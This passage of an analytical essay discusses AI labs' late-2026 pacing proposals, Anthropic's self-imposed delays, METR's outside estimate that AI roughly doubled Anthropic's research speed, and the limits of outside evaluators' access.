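2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first of the three steps. Their order makes sense in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms can sustain a slower pace if they can see that the others are holding back. The third step comes with conditions, however. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* explains that Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips from China and stop it from copying American models.

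Altman agreed the same day. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes his reply, in which he wrote that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI in recent weeks and that his company would give evaluators the same kind of access. Elon Musk also endorsed the call, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought companies were more likely to withhold new capabilities from the public than to slow their research. Governments were less welcoming. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto) reports that President Trump refused a slowdown and that China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to preserve American dominance.

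Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, added specific figures. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* describes two delays that Anthropic imposed on itself. Anthropic moved the start of its next model's initial training from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and says it used the time to find and fix over 18,000 security issues. It will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve future models. Amodei wants the law to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

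Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He had compared the September plan to a driver near a cliff in thick fog who slows down from 90 km/h to 50, and now thinks that 85 would have been fairer. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that it would take six more generations of Claude for self-improvement to run its course. Some arithmetic on this assumption shows how far apart the promise and the proposal are:

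| Wait per model | Total over six generations |
|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic's own rule) | 12 weeks |
| 60 days (proposed for law) | About 12 months |
| 90 days (proposed for law) | About 18 months |

So the legal proposal could provide something like the extra year that Amodei asked for in September, but the voluntary rule couldn't. These totals are upper limits, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait.

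Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company can check the delay, since only Anthropic knew the original date and will decide when it is ready. Tech Trenches concedes that something was probably moved, because the prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing in November mentioned the delay and a false statement there would carry legal risk. It also points out that Anthropic kept releasing products throughout the autumn.

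Evaluators were supposed to solve this problem. Amodei says they have begun work at Anthropic, but thezvi reports that neither company has given them the full access it promised, partly to protect trade secrets. By early December 2026, the two leading companies had agreed on the principle of pacing and each had made some pauses independently, but they had not agreed on a common speed limit.

### How long does a lead last?

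A lead helps safety only if it lasts long enough to use. Amodei's "several-month" lead is the gap between Anthropic and its closest competitors. It is in the same range as the 3 to 12 months by which open-weight models are behind, which is a separate gap.

Both also compare only what is public. Companies have stronger models that they haven't released, so a firm may be further ahead than it looks, or may wrongly believe it's ahead. This makes it harder to apply a policy that requires clear evidence about competitors.

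Faster research shortens leads in calendar time. If competitors would have needed six months to reach the leader's current position, and everyone's research doubles in speed, they need only three. The time the leader can spend on caution shrinks in the same proportion, even if its technical advantage is unchanged.

Secrets are harder to time than leads, but Anthropic evidently thinks some of its own are worth keeping. When outsiders studied how fast its research was going, the company redacted most of the evidence they had found most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes co-founder Sam McCandlish's defence that the details were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster. In 2023 Steiner considered the strategic case for such secrecy weak but expected it to improve as companies got close to superintelligence.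 If McCandlish is right, the case is now improving, although a commercial motive would lead to the same redactions.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The outsiders were from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside look at whether AI now accelerates its own development. A small team spent 11 weeks on it. They examined scores for unreleased models and data on computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees.

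METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports a speedup of 1.9 times on the company's own index of benchmarks, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the speedup. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but with much less confidence. On a simple reading, without AI, Anthropic would have been improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before.

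The figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other labs, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, and tasks that are easy to check may exaggerate the real improvement.

Anthropic's own figures point in the same direction but vary enormously:

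| Measure | Value | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Speedup in the documentation for the Haiku 5.5 model | 1.7 times | Anthropic |
| Speedup including newer, unreleased models | 1.9 times | METR, using Anthropic's data |
| Share of its AI research that Claude "leads", August 2026 | 26%, up from under 1% in February | Anthropic, with ratings by its own models |
| Employees' estimates of how much faster they work | Up to 12 times | Informal polls at Anthropic |

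METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and one person's speedup isn't the same as the company's. Its interviews suggested that researchers still use AI mainly as an assistant. This is consistent with the 26% figure, because Claude can lead a task while a person supervises it.

The result matters for Anthropic's policy as well as for forecasts. The policy sets a threshold for automated research at roughly double the rate of AI progress between 2018 and 2024, which is meant to match its definition of a "highly capable" model. Version 3.4 specifies that overall progress has to accelerate, so AI assistance doesn't count if it only offsets a slowdown from other causes. Anthropic had earlier found no sustained doubling. But thezvi relates in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's Ajeya Cotra, after reading the new report,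 wrote that the threshold seemed to have been crossed already. If she's right, the commitments to delay now apply whenever the evidence about competitors is clear enough. McCandlish said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stands.

### Is AI speeding up safety research too?

METR's estimate measures capabilities, so it leaves this question open. If AI speeds up capabilities research more than alignment research, the odds get worse, as in the four-node game. There's some reason to fear this, because the tasks in Anthropic's index have clear answers, unlike much alignment research.

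Some evidence points the other way. Current models are much better subjects for safety research than those of 2023, and Amodei calls them "an almost endless gold mine" of insight into how alignment succeeds and fails. The 18,000 security fixes show that a company can do a lot of defensive work when it reassigns staff to it. But finding software faults is among the easier kinds of safety work to check, and the fixes came from reassigning staff during a delay, so they are weak evidence of how much AI speeds up alignment research.

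The 14-day rule is an attempt to create the difference deliberately. During the wait, Anthropic may use a new model for alignment and security but not to make future models more capable. This is a very pure form of differential progress, but Anthropic itself has to decide which kind of work each project is, and RLHF, for example, would have been hard to classify.

### Working from behind

Few groups can afford to train a frontier model, so most academic and nonprofit researchers must instead work on theory, study open-weight models, test companies' systems or help governments write rules. Anthropic's argument about access implies that much of this work will miss the most important problems. But if open-weight models stay as close to the frontier as they are now, within about a year academics will be able to study models as strong as the ones Amodei now thinks we can learn so much from. They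 still won't be able to see how a company trains its models or be the first to study the newest dangers.

METR, for example, gained inside access without building anything comparable. Its estimate changed the expectations of many people, including its own staff, who hadn't anticipated such a large acceleration. In the tech-tree game, producing such an estimate would count as politics. The large companies have little reason to produce these estimates for one another, and readers have little reason to trust a company's measurement of itself.

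The weakness of METR's position is that it depended on Anthropic, which invited it, chose what data to share and had the right to redact anything that wasn't public. METR could disclose that Anthropic had used this right, and it listed the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, but readers still have to take much of its judgement on trust. An organisation that needs an invitation for its next study may also find it harder to be blunt, though METR did publish a conclusion that was inconvenient for a company calling for a slowdown.

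A legal right of access would make outside evaluators less dependent, and embedding evaluators is one of the five principles Amodei proposes for legislation. Such a law would also weaken one of Anthropic's reasons for being at the frontier. If safety researchers could study the strongest models wherever they were built, they would have less need for a safety-focused company to build them.
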